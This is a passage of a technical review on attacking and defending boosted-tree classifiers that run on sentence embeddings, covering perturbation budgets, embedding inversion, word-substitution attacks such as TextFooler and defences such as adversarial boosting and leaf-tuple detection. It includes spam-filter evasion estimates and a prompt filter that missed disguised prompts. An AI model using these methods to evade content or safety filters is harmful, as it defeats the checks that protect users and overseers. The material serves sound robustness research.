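Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, trained logistic regression on only the first few coordinates of each embedding. They averaged the scores over five tasks, including detecting toxic comments and sorting film reviews. For two large encoders that take an instruction along with the text, 8 of about 4,000 coordinates were enough to keep almost the full score. With one of them, gte-Qwen2, 2 of 3,584 coordinates scored 76.3, slightly above the 75.7 scored with all 1,024 coordinates of the older encoder E5-large. Choosing the coordinates at random worked about as well as taking the first ones.

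Some encoders are less redundant. E5-large, for example, lost accuracy steadily as coordinates were removed. BGE-small, the encoder in Ahmed and colleagues' prompt filter, is probably more like the E5 models, since it is also small and uses a short prefix instead of a full instruction. Milder redundancy still seems to be common. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites Takeshita and colleagues' finding that removing a random half of the coordinates does little harm to classification.

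If a classifier can predict the class from almost any 8 coordinates, then an attacker who changes 8 still leaves thousands of others that it could use. Changing 8 may therefore not be enough to flip the classifier's prediction, depending on how much its trees use the unchanged coordinates.

Ordinary boosting may lose this protection. If two coordinates are nearly identical and the trees have already split on the first, splitting on the second in the same place gains almost nothing. The model may therefore rely on the first alone, and an attacker then has to change only that one. If the trees use both about equally, each gets about half of their combined split gain, so ranking coordinates by gain can place both too low. Training each tree on a random subset of the coordinates, a standard XGBoost option, should spread the splits more widely, but its effect on the robustness of embedding classifiers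 is untested.

In the earlier rough calculation for the prompt filter, each helpful reversal lowers the score by 0.05 and the attacker needs a total drop of 2.5. The filter makes about 2.6 comparisons per coordinate. If moving a coordinate as far as necessary reverses half of them in the attacker's favour, changing one coordinate lowers the score by about 0.065. The attacker would then need to change about 38 coordinates, a tenth of the total. An attacker who picked the most useful coordinates first would need fewer.

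### Changing one coordinate of a unit-length vector

Many systems scale every embedding to length 1. If one coordinate changes from a to b, rescaling multiplies each of the others by

√((1 − b²) / (1 − a²))

A small change to one coordinate barely affects the others. Lowering one coordinate from 0.05 to 0.04 raises another coordinate of 0.05 by only about 0.00002. But raising one from 0.05 to 0.30 shrinks all the others by 4.5%, so a coordinate of 0.05 falls by about 0.002, which can be enough to cross a nearby threshold.

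Rescaling changes almost every coordinate, so the ℓ0 norm no longer measures how many the attacker chose to change. An evaluator should count those coordinates directly, then check which class the classifier predicts for the rescaled vector.

An attacker can avoid rescaling by changing a second coordinate to compensate. In the first example, raising a spare coordinate from 0.05 to about 0.058 restores the length. The best spare coordinate is one with no threshold between those values. Changing a single coordinate preserves the length only if it flips the sign and keeps the size the same.

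### Converting between norms

If an attacker changes k coordinates by ε each, the vector moves an ℓ2 distance of ε√k. For the earlier example of 0.01 in all 384 coordinates, that is 0.196. For a change at right angles to the original unit vector, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is

1 / √(1 + 0.196²) ≈ 0.981

A change of 0.01 is about 20% of the coordinates' root mean square, which is 0.051. If every coordinate changes by ε, this fraction equals the ℓ2 distance, because both are ε√384.

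| ℓ∞ change to all 384 coordinates | Share of a typical coordinate | ℓ2 distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.9998 |
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.098 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 0.196 | 0.981 |
| 0.02 | 39% | 0.392 | 0.931 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.980 | 0.714 |
| 0.3 | 588% | 5.879 | 0.168 |

The same ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker move a longer embedding farther in Euclidean distance. Changing each of 1,536 coordinates by 0.01 moves the vector by 0.392, twice as far as with 384 coordinates.

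An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.196 can also concentrate the change in a few coordinates, changing 16 of them by 0.049 each or one by 0.196, which is almost four times the size of a typical coordinate. An ℓ∞ budget suits attacks on a model with many thresholds close to the embedding, while an ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker cross a few distant ones.

### Why a budget of 0.3 does not carry over

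On digit images, a model can defend itself against a budget of 0.3 by placing its thresholds near the middle of the brightness scale.

If every embedding coordinate lies between −0.15 and 0.15, the attacker can replace the whole vector. Every classifier that predicts both classes then has a robust error of 100%, so the test cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one.

Rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem. A budget of 0.3 then means 30% of the coordinate's range, or 0.09 on the original scale. Changing all 384 coordinates by that much moves the embedding an ℓ2 distance of 1.76, more than the 1.41 between two embeddings at right angles. Rescaling has little effect on the trees because their thresholds scale with the data.

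### Choosing a budget from the spread

A better budget allows each coordinate to change by a fixed fraction c of its own standard deviation:

ε_i = c · σ_i

Rajhans and Khawarey in effect did this by standardising their features and allowing changes of up to 0.30. For embeddings, the evaluator should measure σ_i on the training texts, after any scaling to length 1.

A coordinate's spread can be much smaller than its typical size, because some encoders give certain coordinates similar values for all texts. For unit-length embeddings, the average variance per coordinate is (1 − m)/d, where d is the number of coordinates and m is the average cosine similarity between two random texts. With 384 coordinates and c = 0.3, the allowed change is about 0.015 if m is 0, as in the earlier estimate, but about 0.008 if m is 0.7.

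If every coordinate changes by c standard deviations, the vector moves c/√2 times the typical (root-mean-square) distance between two random texts. For c = 0.3, that is 21%, whatever the encoder or the number of coordinates. A fixed change of 0.01 to all 384 coordinates moves the vector 14% of that distance if m is 0, but 25% if m is 0.7.

Separate limits for each coordinate still ignore the way coordinates vary together. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated that embeddings of Wikipedia texts from E5-small, an encoder with 384 coordinates, have an intrinsic dimension of about 40. This means that the embeddings lie close to a curved surface that about 40 numbers can describe. An attacker who changes coordinates independently will usually leave that surface, even if each change is small. The Mahalanobis distance,

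√(δᵀ C⁻¹ δ)

where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, counts a change as larger if embeddings rarely vary in that direction. It captures only straight-line relationships between coordinates, so it can still miss the curvature of the surface.

An evaluator can check the choice of c by making harmless edits to a few hundred texts, such as adding typing errors or replacing words with synonyms, and recording how many standard deviations each coordinate moves. If typing errors already move the coordinates by 0.2 standard deviations, a test at c = 0.05 is too lenient.

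## Can an attacker who controls only the text produce the required embedding?

An attacker who controls only the text usually can't produce the exact embedding found by a vector-level attack, because it may not be the embedding of any text. But the attacker rarely needs an exact match, since any wording that the classifier mislabels will work. Even a typo can move the embedding much farther than the perturbation budgets in most vector-level tests allow.

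Researchers have used real sentence encoders to measure how far text edits move embeddings and how well an attacker can turn an embedding back into text. The classifiers in these studies are neural networks. Nobody appears to have published a test of a text attack tailored to boosted trees on sentence embeddings.

### Why a small box may contain no other text

An attacker can change text only in discrete steps, such as replacing a word. Changing "claim your prize today" to "claim your prize now" makes the embedding jump from one point to another, with no message in between. With images, an attacker can change the brightness of a pixel in tiny steps, so almost every point near an image is another valid image.

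Short texts cover the embedding space thinly. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows roughly 10^45 strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If each of 384 coordinates has a range of 0.2, dividing each range into steps of 0.02 gives 10^384 cells, so almost all cells contain no embedding of a ten-token text.

For strings longer than about 86 tokens, there are more strings than cells, so counting alone can't show whether a given cell is reachable. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that embeddings lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the embeddings have coordinates, so reachable embeddings may be fairly dense along that surface and very rare away from it.

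*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they should represent. The gap also occurs when an encoder places sentences with different meanings in the same region.

They measured the gap on 3,400 questions asking whether a chatbot is a robot and 989 medical queries. The encoder was a version of MiniLM, and the classifier was a small neural network with 30 inputs. Around each sentence's vector they drew a cube extending 0.005 in both directions along every coordinate. They then introduced typos, deleted or reordered words, and made other small edits, and counted how many of the edited sentences fell inside any cube.

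Proofs that the network gave the right class throughout a cube succeeded in 89% and 98% of cases, but they covered almost no new sentences. Only 1.95% of 144,500 edited robot questions and 10 of 11,209 edited medical queries fell inside the cubes.

### Regions built from edited sentences

Casadio and colleagues' alternative is to let real edits determine the shape of the region. They call the result a semantic subspace and build it in four steps:

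1. Make several edited versions of a sentence.
2. Embed the original and all the edited versions.
3. Rotate the axes to line up with the directions in which the data vary most.
4. For each coordinate, take the interval from the lowest to the highest value.

If the original text and two edited versions have the values 0.021, 0.034 and 0.048 in one coordinate of their embeddings, the box runs from 0.021 to 0.048 in that coordinate. The box is wider in coordinates that the edits change more.

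The table compares these boxes with the cubes. ERAN is a fast proof program that uses approximations, and Marabou is a slower, more precise one.

| Region around each sentence | Proved with ERAN | Proved with Marabou | Edited sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cube of 0.005 | 88.7% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, cube of 0.05 | 0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot questions, box from word edits | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
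| Medical queries, cube of 0.005 | 97.9% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical queries, cube of 0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical queries, box from rewritten sentences | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

The boxes built from edits do better than the large cubes on both measures, although the medical boxes have about 200 times the volume of those cubes, so shape must matter as well as size. Together, the boxes for robot questions fill less than 10^−22 of the space around the training sentences, yet they contain almost half of the edited questions. This supports the idea that reachable embeddings cluster in a tiny part of the space.

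The test somewhat favours the word-edit boxes, because Casadio and colleagues built them with six of the test's eleven kinds of edit. An attacker who rewrites a sentence in some other way may produce an embedding outside them. In a later experiment with more varied edits and a network trained for robustness, the proved boxes contained 70.6% of the edited medical queries but only 21.7% of the edited robot questions. Those shares almost equal the shares of boxes proved, as one would expect if the test reused the sentences that defined the boxes, so they probably overstate how many new wordings the proofs cover.

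Sentences of the wrong class rarely fell into a proved box. In the worst case, 3 of 3,400 boxes for robot questions contained one, and no medical box did. One such sentence was "You a liar", an edited version of "Are you a liar".

Tree classifiers can use the same kind of region, but a developer who wants boxes along the rotated axes would have to rotate the embeddings before training, because each tree compares single coordinates with thresholds.

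### How far typos, synonyms and paraphrases move an embedding

*Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity between original and edited sentences for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 384 coordinates. The examples are short, such as changing "He was happy" to "He was glad". For unit-length vectors, the ℓ2 distance follows from the cosine similarity:

distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

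Dividing it by √384 gives the typical change to one coordinate. The last two columns of the table are root-mean-square values calculated with these conversions.

| Edit | Average cosine similarity | ℓ2 distance | Typical change to a coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.983 | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Spelling variant | 0.956 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Contraction | 0.895 | 0.46 | 0.023 |
| Abbreviation | 0.894 | 0.46 | 0.023 |
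| Word form | 0.881 | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| Synonym | 0.828 | 0.59 | 0.030 |
| Typo | 0.775 | 0.67 | 0.034 |

A typo of about one character moves the embedding farther than a synonym does, probably because the encoder does not recognise the misspelled word. The typo changes the typical coordinate by 0.034, which puts the new vector well outside an ℓ∞ box of 0.01. Even a punctuation change moves coordinates by nearly 0.01 on average.

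A typo moves an embedding's coordinates by about 0.67 standard deviations if random pairs of texts have an average similarity of 0, and by more if that average is higher. The largest perturbation allowed in Rajhans and Khawarey's tests was 0.30. A classifier that passed a test at 0.30 on such embeddings could still fail on an ordinary typo in a short message.

Paraphrases can move an embedding even farther. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase their sentences. With MiniLM, a third of the rephrased robot questions had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original, which is a distance of at least 0.89. The share was only 8% for medical queries. However, two human raters judged that 16% to 18% of a sample of rephrased robot questions meant something completely different from the originals.

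Even faithful rewrites often move the embedding substantially, though. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had people rate how faithfully a language model transformed texts, then compared the ratings with how far a recent encoder's embeddings moved. The rank correlation was only about −0.2 for most kinds of transformation, so poor rewriting does not explain most of the movement. Across eleven encoders, transforming English texts lowered benchmark scores by an average of 8.4 points, or 4.6 without the translation tests.

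Length makes a large difference, since one word has less weight in a long text. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) found that meaning-changing edits moved the embedding farther than meaning-preserving ones in 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but in only 20% to 30% of short, deliberately difficult queries. In Frank and Afli's earlier benchmark, *PTEB* (2025), scores fell after paraphrasing on 18 of 20 datasets, and one of the two exceptions contained longer texts, which also suggests that longer texts withstand changes of wording better.

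However, long documents are not always safe. *SAGE* (2025) tests whether a document's embedding is closer to those of superficially edited copies than to that of a summary, and closer to the summary's than to those of copies with an altered meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, gemini-embedding-001's three scores were all at most 0.33, and text-embedding-3-small's were all at most 0.03. This test is stricter than Koomullil's because the summary has to rank between the two kinds of copies.

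For short messages, no single radius separates harmless rewording from a change of meaning. A box large enough to contain the embeddings of most versions with typos would often also contain the embeddings of sentences that should get a different label.

### Turning a vector back into text

An attacker who has found a vector that fools the trees could try embedding inversion, which means finding a text with that embedding. Most researchers study inversion as a privacy threat, because it can reveal the text behind a leaked vector.

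Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced, works by repeated correction:

1. A trained language model guesses a text from the target vector.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder.
3. A second model looks at the guess, its embedding, the target and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess.
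4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, keeping guesses that come closer to the target.

The first guess alone never recovered a 32-token text exactly. With 50 rounds of correction and several candidates kept at each round, the method recovered 92% of such texts from the encoder GTR-base. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

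| Test | Encoder | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | Health-related instructions | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 24.5% |
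| Elaasar and Lopes | mistral-embed | General instructions | 18.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | General instructions | 11.1% |

In the newer test, Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time, and the older GTR-base was the hardest encoder to invert. The lower rates in this test therefore do not mean that newer encoders resist inversion better.

Later methods need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) trains a text generator on the attacker's own encoder, then uses a small set of leaked embeddings to learn a linear map from the victim's embedding space to the attacker's. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method by Kim and colleagues that needs no leaked embeddings and no advance training. A language model proposes sentences while the attack queries the victim's encoder to learn a similar map. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding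 Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) also uses a language model to propose continuations and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. Inverting one embedding of a web passage took 90 seconds on one GPU.

These methods can produce text whose embedding is close to a target vector, but a vector-level attack on trees may need much more precision. Zhang and colleagues' texts had average similarities to the target of 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the encoder, which correspond to distances of roughly 0.24 to 0.45. Those figures are from before a final step that improves the wording but moves the embedding away from the target. In the earlier five-stump example, a change of 0.0115 was enough to flip the class, so the text would miss the target by at least 20 times that change.

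The target vectors in these tests were also embeddings of real texts. A slightly altered vector may not be the embedding of any text, and the closest real text may well be the original message. When Morris and colleagues added random noise of size 0.01 to each coordinate, their reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. Zhang and colleagues' method still worked at that noise level, but an inverter that tolerates small changes to the vector will tend to return something close to the original text, which undoes the attack.

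Inversion is more useful when the attacker aims for a region of embedding space rather than a single point. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) describes an attack that encodes a text, changes its vector to increase the classifier's error, decodes the new vector into text, and checks whether the classifier misclassifies it. The attack uses gradients, so an attacker facing a tree ensemble would have to replace the gradient step with one of the searches designed for such models. The attacker should also aim well past the decision boundary to allow for the decoder's errors.

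Outside classification, attackers also have reasons to write text that produces a required embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) cites work by Li and colleagues that used a form of inversion to plant documents in a search system.

### Changing words and watching the score

A text attacker can skip the target vector and try new wordings directly. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, is a well-known early method of this kind. It needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters. For a film review, it works like this:

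1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the score for the correct class falls.
2. Start with the word that matters most and collect up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech.
3. Discard replacements that change the sentence's meaning too much, as judged by a separate encoder.
4. If any replacement flips the class, use the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

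Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows some of their results on reviews. The last column gives the similarity between the original and altered texts, as measured by the separate encoder.

| Reviews and classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 | 0.65 |
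| Long film reviews, BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| Business reviews, BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 | 0.74 |
| Long film reviews, recurrent network | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 | 0.87 |

These classifiers are now old, but text attacks still often succeed more than 90% of the time against modern transformer classifiers, according to *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025). Attacks can succeed even when the rewrites are poor, though. On news articles, attacks on BERT produced rewrites with a similarity of only 0.57 to the original text.

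TextFooler uses no gradients, so an attacker could run it unchanged against an encoder followed by boosted trees. The trees' output is flat between thresholds, which defeats attacks that estimate slopes, such as ZOO. This should be a much smaller obstacle for TextFooler, because replacing a word moves many embedding coordinates far enough to cross thresholds.

A rough calculation illustrates the effect for a spam filter with 250 trees of depth four and thresholds spread evenly over a range of 0.2 in each coordinate. If a synonym in a short message moves the typical coordinate by 0.030, it reverses roughly a tenth of the 1,000 comparisons. If each reversal raises or lowers the score by 0.05 at random, the 100 reversals mostly cancel, leaving a typical net change of 0.05 × √100, or 0.5.

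An attacker who tries 20 synonyms for a word could expect the best one to lower the score by about 0.9. Three such replacements would be enough to lower it by 2.5, which takes a spam probability from 0.80 to about 0.25. The true number of replacements could be quite different, because the reversals are not independent, a word in a long message moves the embedding less, and thresholds in a trained model are not evenly spread.

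The closest published evidence on a complete system comes from Ahmed and colleagues, whose best classifier missed all 60 disguised prompts in a test at its default threshold. This shows that rewriting can defeat boosted trees on embeddings. But nobody had tailored the prompts to the trees, so the test does not establish how many words an attacker would have to change, how many queries that would take, or whether trees are easier to fool than a linear model on the same embeddings.

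### When an attacker can change the vector itself

Some systems expose their vectors. Morris and colleagues describe hosted databases to which the data owner sends only embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes add that vectors can also be exposed in a cache, in transit between services, or in a compromised store. Both papers consider an attacker who reads the vectors. To fool a classifier, the attacker must also alter them, by getting write access to the store, intercepting unprotected traffic, or controlling the device that computes the embedding.

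An attacker who controls the embedding itself often has no reason to make a small change. A spammer whose own device sends the embedding could submit the embedding of a harmless message alongside the spam. Robustness within a small box does not protect against this swap. To prevent it, the system would have to compute the embedding from the text itself, or verify that nobody has altered it since a trusted encoder produced it.

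Small changes matter when something else limits how far the attacker can move the vector. A service might compare the submitted vector with a fresh embedding and reject large differences. A search engine might also use the same vector, so the attacker has to keep it close to the original for people to find the document.

Vectors can also change slightly without an attacker. Storing a coordinate with a range of 0.3 in 256 levels changes it by up to about 0.0006, and some training texts lie closer than that to a threshold.

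### Whether vector-level tests are realistic

Casadio and colleagues call results for the smallest cubes "pragmatically useless" because the cubes contain almost no new sentences. Their numbers support this for an attacker who can only write text. A proof for such a cube does not cover most typos, and an attack inside it may produce a vector that is not the embedding of any text.

The argument for vector-level tests such as Kantchelian and colleagues' is that they measure a worst case without requiring researchers to predict an attacker's edits. Casadio and colleagues also see value in guarantees for geometric regions, because each guarantee covers infinitely many vectors, including those of sentences nobody has written yet. This argument gets stronger as the regions approach the size of the changes that real edits make to an embedding, but guarantees for large regions are much harder to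 prove.

Casadio and colleagues' training experiments provide some indirect evidence on whether a model that resists changes to the vector also resists changes to the text. For robot questions, training the network against attacks inside cubes of 0.05 raised the share of word-edit boxes that Marabou could verify from 11.7% to 41.9%. Training on the word-edit boxes themselves raised it to 45.1%. For medical queries, training on the cubes raised the share of verified boxes from 61.6% to 66.2%, while training on boxes from rewritten sentences raised it to 82.2%.

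Vector-level robustness can therefore carry over to regions based on real edits, though sometimes only slightly. Both measurements concern neural networks and test regions of vectors instead of running an attack on the text. A developer choosing between two tree models could use a vector-level test to compare how close their thresholds lie to the data, but would need to attack the text to estimate how often a spammer could evade the classifier.

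## Do adversarial training and other empirical defences work?

Adversarial training can make boosted trees harder to fool, but the gains vary widely between datasets and may not extend beyond the kind of attack used in training. Researchers have reported higher success rates for some other defences, but often against attackers who did not know about the defence.

The experiments below use images and tabular data, not sentence embeddings. One defence passes embeddings to boosted trees, but those embeddings represent categories such as email domains rather than texts.

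### Why boosting makes adversarial training harder

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss under the worst allowed change to each input:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

To adversarially train a neural network, the developer attacks the current network, updates its weights using the altered inputs, and repeats this many times. All the weights keep changing until training ends, so the whole network can learn from the latest attacks.

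Boosting adds one tree at a time and never revises the earlier ones, so altered inputs made in round 500 can influence only the 500th tree and those after it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees may remain the weak point of the finished model.

Suppose an early stump adds 0.4 to the ensemble score if coordinate 17 is above 0.031 and subtracts 0.4 otherwise, where a high score means "harmful". A harmful text has a value of 0.033 at that coordinate. An attack lowers it to 0.030, which reduces the score by 0.8, and the developer adds the altered copy to the training data with the label "harmful". A later tree can't move the stump's threshold. It could cancel the stump by adding the opposite amounts at the same threshold, but then the stump would no longer help classify other texts. If the later tree instead raises the copy's score by testing other coordinates, the next attack can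 still reduce the stump's contribution by 0.8 by crossing the same threshold.

Generating the altered inputs is also slow, because trees have no gradient to follow. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) report that their search takes 1 to 10 seconds per input. At that speed, one pass over 100,000 inputs would take between 28 hours and 12 days.

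### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues got around the speed problem with symbolic prediction, their fast search that changes one coordinate at a time. They used it to train a boosted model on the handwritten 2s and 6s, a method they call adversarial boosting. Each round has four steps:

1. For each of the 11,876 training images, change up to 28 pixels so as to lower the current model's score for the correct class as far as possible.
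2. Add the altered images to the originals, with their correct labels.
3. Build the next tree on this doubled training set.
4. Discard the altered images and make new ones against the enlarged model.

Over 1,000 rounds, this produced about 11.9 million altered images, though no single tree trained on more than 24,000. The trees needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate. The hardened model misclassified 0.20% of the 1,990 ordinary test images, compared with 0.25% for the original model. That is a difference of one image, so the hardening had no measurable effect on ordinary accuracy.

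The hardened model was the most robust of the models compared under the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, but it was less robust than the ordinary boosted trees under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The solver did not finish on the hardened model, but this cannot explain its lower robustness, because the true distances can be no larger than the reported ones.

The attacker had full access to the hardened model, so the defence did not depend on secrecy, and the test was fair in that important respect.

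Chen and colleagues think the non-robust early trees may explain the losses in the other norms. The choice of training attack is another possible cause. A model that withstands large changes to 28 pixels has to spread its decision over many pixels, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change all of those pixels slightly at once. Chen and colleagues' own training method improved ℓ∞ robustness on the same images, but it both protects the trees from the first round onward and targets the ℓ∞ norm, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

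Adversarial boosting, as published, is poorly suited to text attacks on an embedding classifier. It trains the model against large changes to a few coordinates, but changing a word usually moves almost every coordinate of the embedding a little. A developer could replace the search in step 1 with one that makes small changes to all coordinates, but the early trees might still be a weakness.

*Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. In their experiments, models trained with existing methods either lost much of their performance under attack or performed poorly when not attacked, while adversarially trained trees offered a very good compromise between the two. This is compatible with Kantchelian and colleagues' result, since a model can resist the attacks it was trained on and still be weak against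 others.

### Retraining on attacked inputs

A simpler approach is to attack a finished model once, add the altered inputs to the training data, and train a new model from scratch. Every tree, including the first, then learns from the altered inputs. But those inputs were tailored to the old model, and the new one may have different weaknesses.

Rajhans and Khawarey tried this with Square Attack, the score-based random search that makes full-size changes. They generated altered inputs with a budget of 0.30 standard deviations, added enough to enlarge the training set by 25%, and retrained. The table shows the effect on their robustness index, which is the accuracy under attack averaged over all budgets up to 0.30.

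| Data | Model | Index under Square Attack before retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | +0.383 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | −0.049 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | about 0.30 | +0.075 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | +0.156 |

XGBoost on the phishing data improved most, from 0.372 to 0.755, and its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001. The random forest on the same data got slightly worse. Rajhans and Khawarey think the training budget was too large for a model that was already fairly robust, and they recommend tuning the budget. The decline may also be partly noise, since the forest's starting index was 0.793 in their main comparison and 0.769 in this one.

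The gain for the random forest on UNSW-NB15, a network traffic dataset, is misleading because the retrained forest still classified only 7% of the attacked inputs correctly at a budget of 0.30.

The phishing result probably depends heavily on the features, many of which take only a few widely spaced values. Training on altered copies can move a threshold into the empty gap between two values with almost no loss of accuracy. Embedding coordinates have no such gaps, so the smaller gain on UNSW-NB15 is probably a better guide for embeddings.

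The attacker in these tests could query the retrained model and so search for inputs that fooled it. However, the main test used Square Attack, the same method that had produced the training examples, with only 150 queries per input. A model could learn to withstand the changes Square Attack makes while remaining vulnerable to others.

UNSW-NB15 provides some evidence against this, because XGBoost's index there rose by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. But Rajhans and Khawarey did not run the leaf-tuple attack or an exact solver, so 0.755 is only an upper limit on the phishing model's index under the best possible attack.

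A developer could repeat the process, attacking each new model and adding the altered inputs to the training data. This would reduce the mismatch between those inputs and the current model while still training every tree on them. Each repetition requires a full round of attacks and training.

### The symmetry defence

*Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, by Blerta Lindqvist, instead transforms each input before classifying it, in the hope that the attacker's changes will no longer fool the model.

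The basic version scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and trains the classifier on each example and an inverted copy, in which every value a becomes 1 − a. It then inverts each new input and classifies only the inverted version. This can undo an attack because XGBoost does not treat an input and its inverted copy in exactly the same way. For 17 of 500 clothing images, for example, the model put the image and its inverted copy in different classes.

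Lindqvist first tested attackers who did not know about the inversion. They attacked the trained model directly, and the system then inverted their altered inputs before classifying them. Both attacks in the table below fooled ordinary models on every input. The table shows how many attacked inputs the defended model classified correctly, with and without the inversion. The Cube attack is a score-based random search similar to Square Attack.

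| Data | HopSkipJump, inverted | HopSkipJump, not inverted | Cube attack, inverted | Cube attack, not inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 29.9% | 0% | 38.8% | 36.6% |
| Diabetes | 62.8% | 0% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| IJCNN benchmark | 61.7% | 0% | 46.6% | 55.7% |
| Forest cover | 77.0% | 0% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 91.5% | 0% | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| Clothing images | 93.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 97.8% |

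The inversion undid many of HopSkipJump's changes but made little difference to the Cube attack, which often failed to fool the model even without it. HopSkipJump fooled the same model on every input when there was no inversion, so the Cube attack's failures don't show that the model was robust.

The zeros in the table come from an attacker who queried the same classifier that later judged the result. An attacker can defeat the defence this way because the deployed system returns the labels it assigns after the inversion. The attack therefore accounts for the inversion even if the attacker doesn't know about it. The defence works only against someone who attacks a copy of the model without the inversion step.

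Inversion doesn't help against a white-box attacker who knows about it either. The test "1 − a is below τ" is the same as "a is above 1 − τ", so a system that inverts its input and then runs a tree ensemble is itself a tree ensemble with mirrored thresholds. The exact solver and the leaf-tuple attack work on it as on any other.

A stronger version of the defence uses four forms of each image: the original, inverted, mirrored left to right, and both mirrored and inverted. The classifier trains on all four, and the system assigns a class that at least two of the four predictions share. Lindqvist tested this on clothing images against attackers who knew about the defence. Against one label-only attack, SignOPT, accuracy on the attacked images was between 84% and 98%, depending on which form the attacker started from.

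However, these attackers appear to have fooled the model on one form at a time, not the vote over all four. An attacker who knew the whole defence would attack the vote, which a label-only method can do by querying the complete system. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

The four-way vote also needs a second symmetry, which Lindqvist notes is usually missing from data other than images. The natural way to invert an embedding would be to reverse the sign of every coordinate, but embeddings have no counterpart to a mirror image.

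Adding the inverted copies also increased the number of splits by 27% to 111% on eight of nine datasets, which may matter more to developers. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Decision Trees and a Symmetry Defense*, Lindqvist (2025) suggests that the extra splits divide the input space into smaller regions, which brings the decision boundary closer to the data. Lindqvist also argues that the minimal adversarial distance may be an inadequate measure of robustness, because training on fewer examples can increase it. But if the boundary is closer, smaller changes can alter a prediction, so the finding is better read as a warning that extra training data can make a tree model easier to fool.

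*TTTS* describes another change at prediction time, which makes the path through a decision tree partly random and simulates the path repeatedly without altering the tree. Tests on 50 tabular datasets gave promising results. Randomness can slow an attack that relies on precise answers, but an attacker who can repeat a query can average out much of it.

### Detecting unusual combinations of leaves

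A system can try to recognise an attacked input and refuse to classify it, instead of trying to classify it correctly. Devos, Perini and colleagues do this in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* by looking at the input's leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches.

An ensemble usually has far more possible leaf tuples than there are training examples. On a dataset of 20,600 California housing records with eight features, an XGBoost model with only eight trees had 385,214 possible tuples. Training examples of one class tend to reach leaves that favour that class. An attack switches just enough leaves to flip the prediction, which can produce a tuple unlike any in the training data.

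The detector works in four steps:

1. Record the leaf tuple of every correctly classified training example.
2. Find the class and leaf tuple of the new input.
3. Compare the tuple with those of the training examples of the same predicted class, and count the leaves that differ from the closest one. This count is the OC-score.
4. Refuse to classify the input if the count is above a chosen limit.

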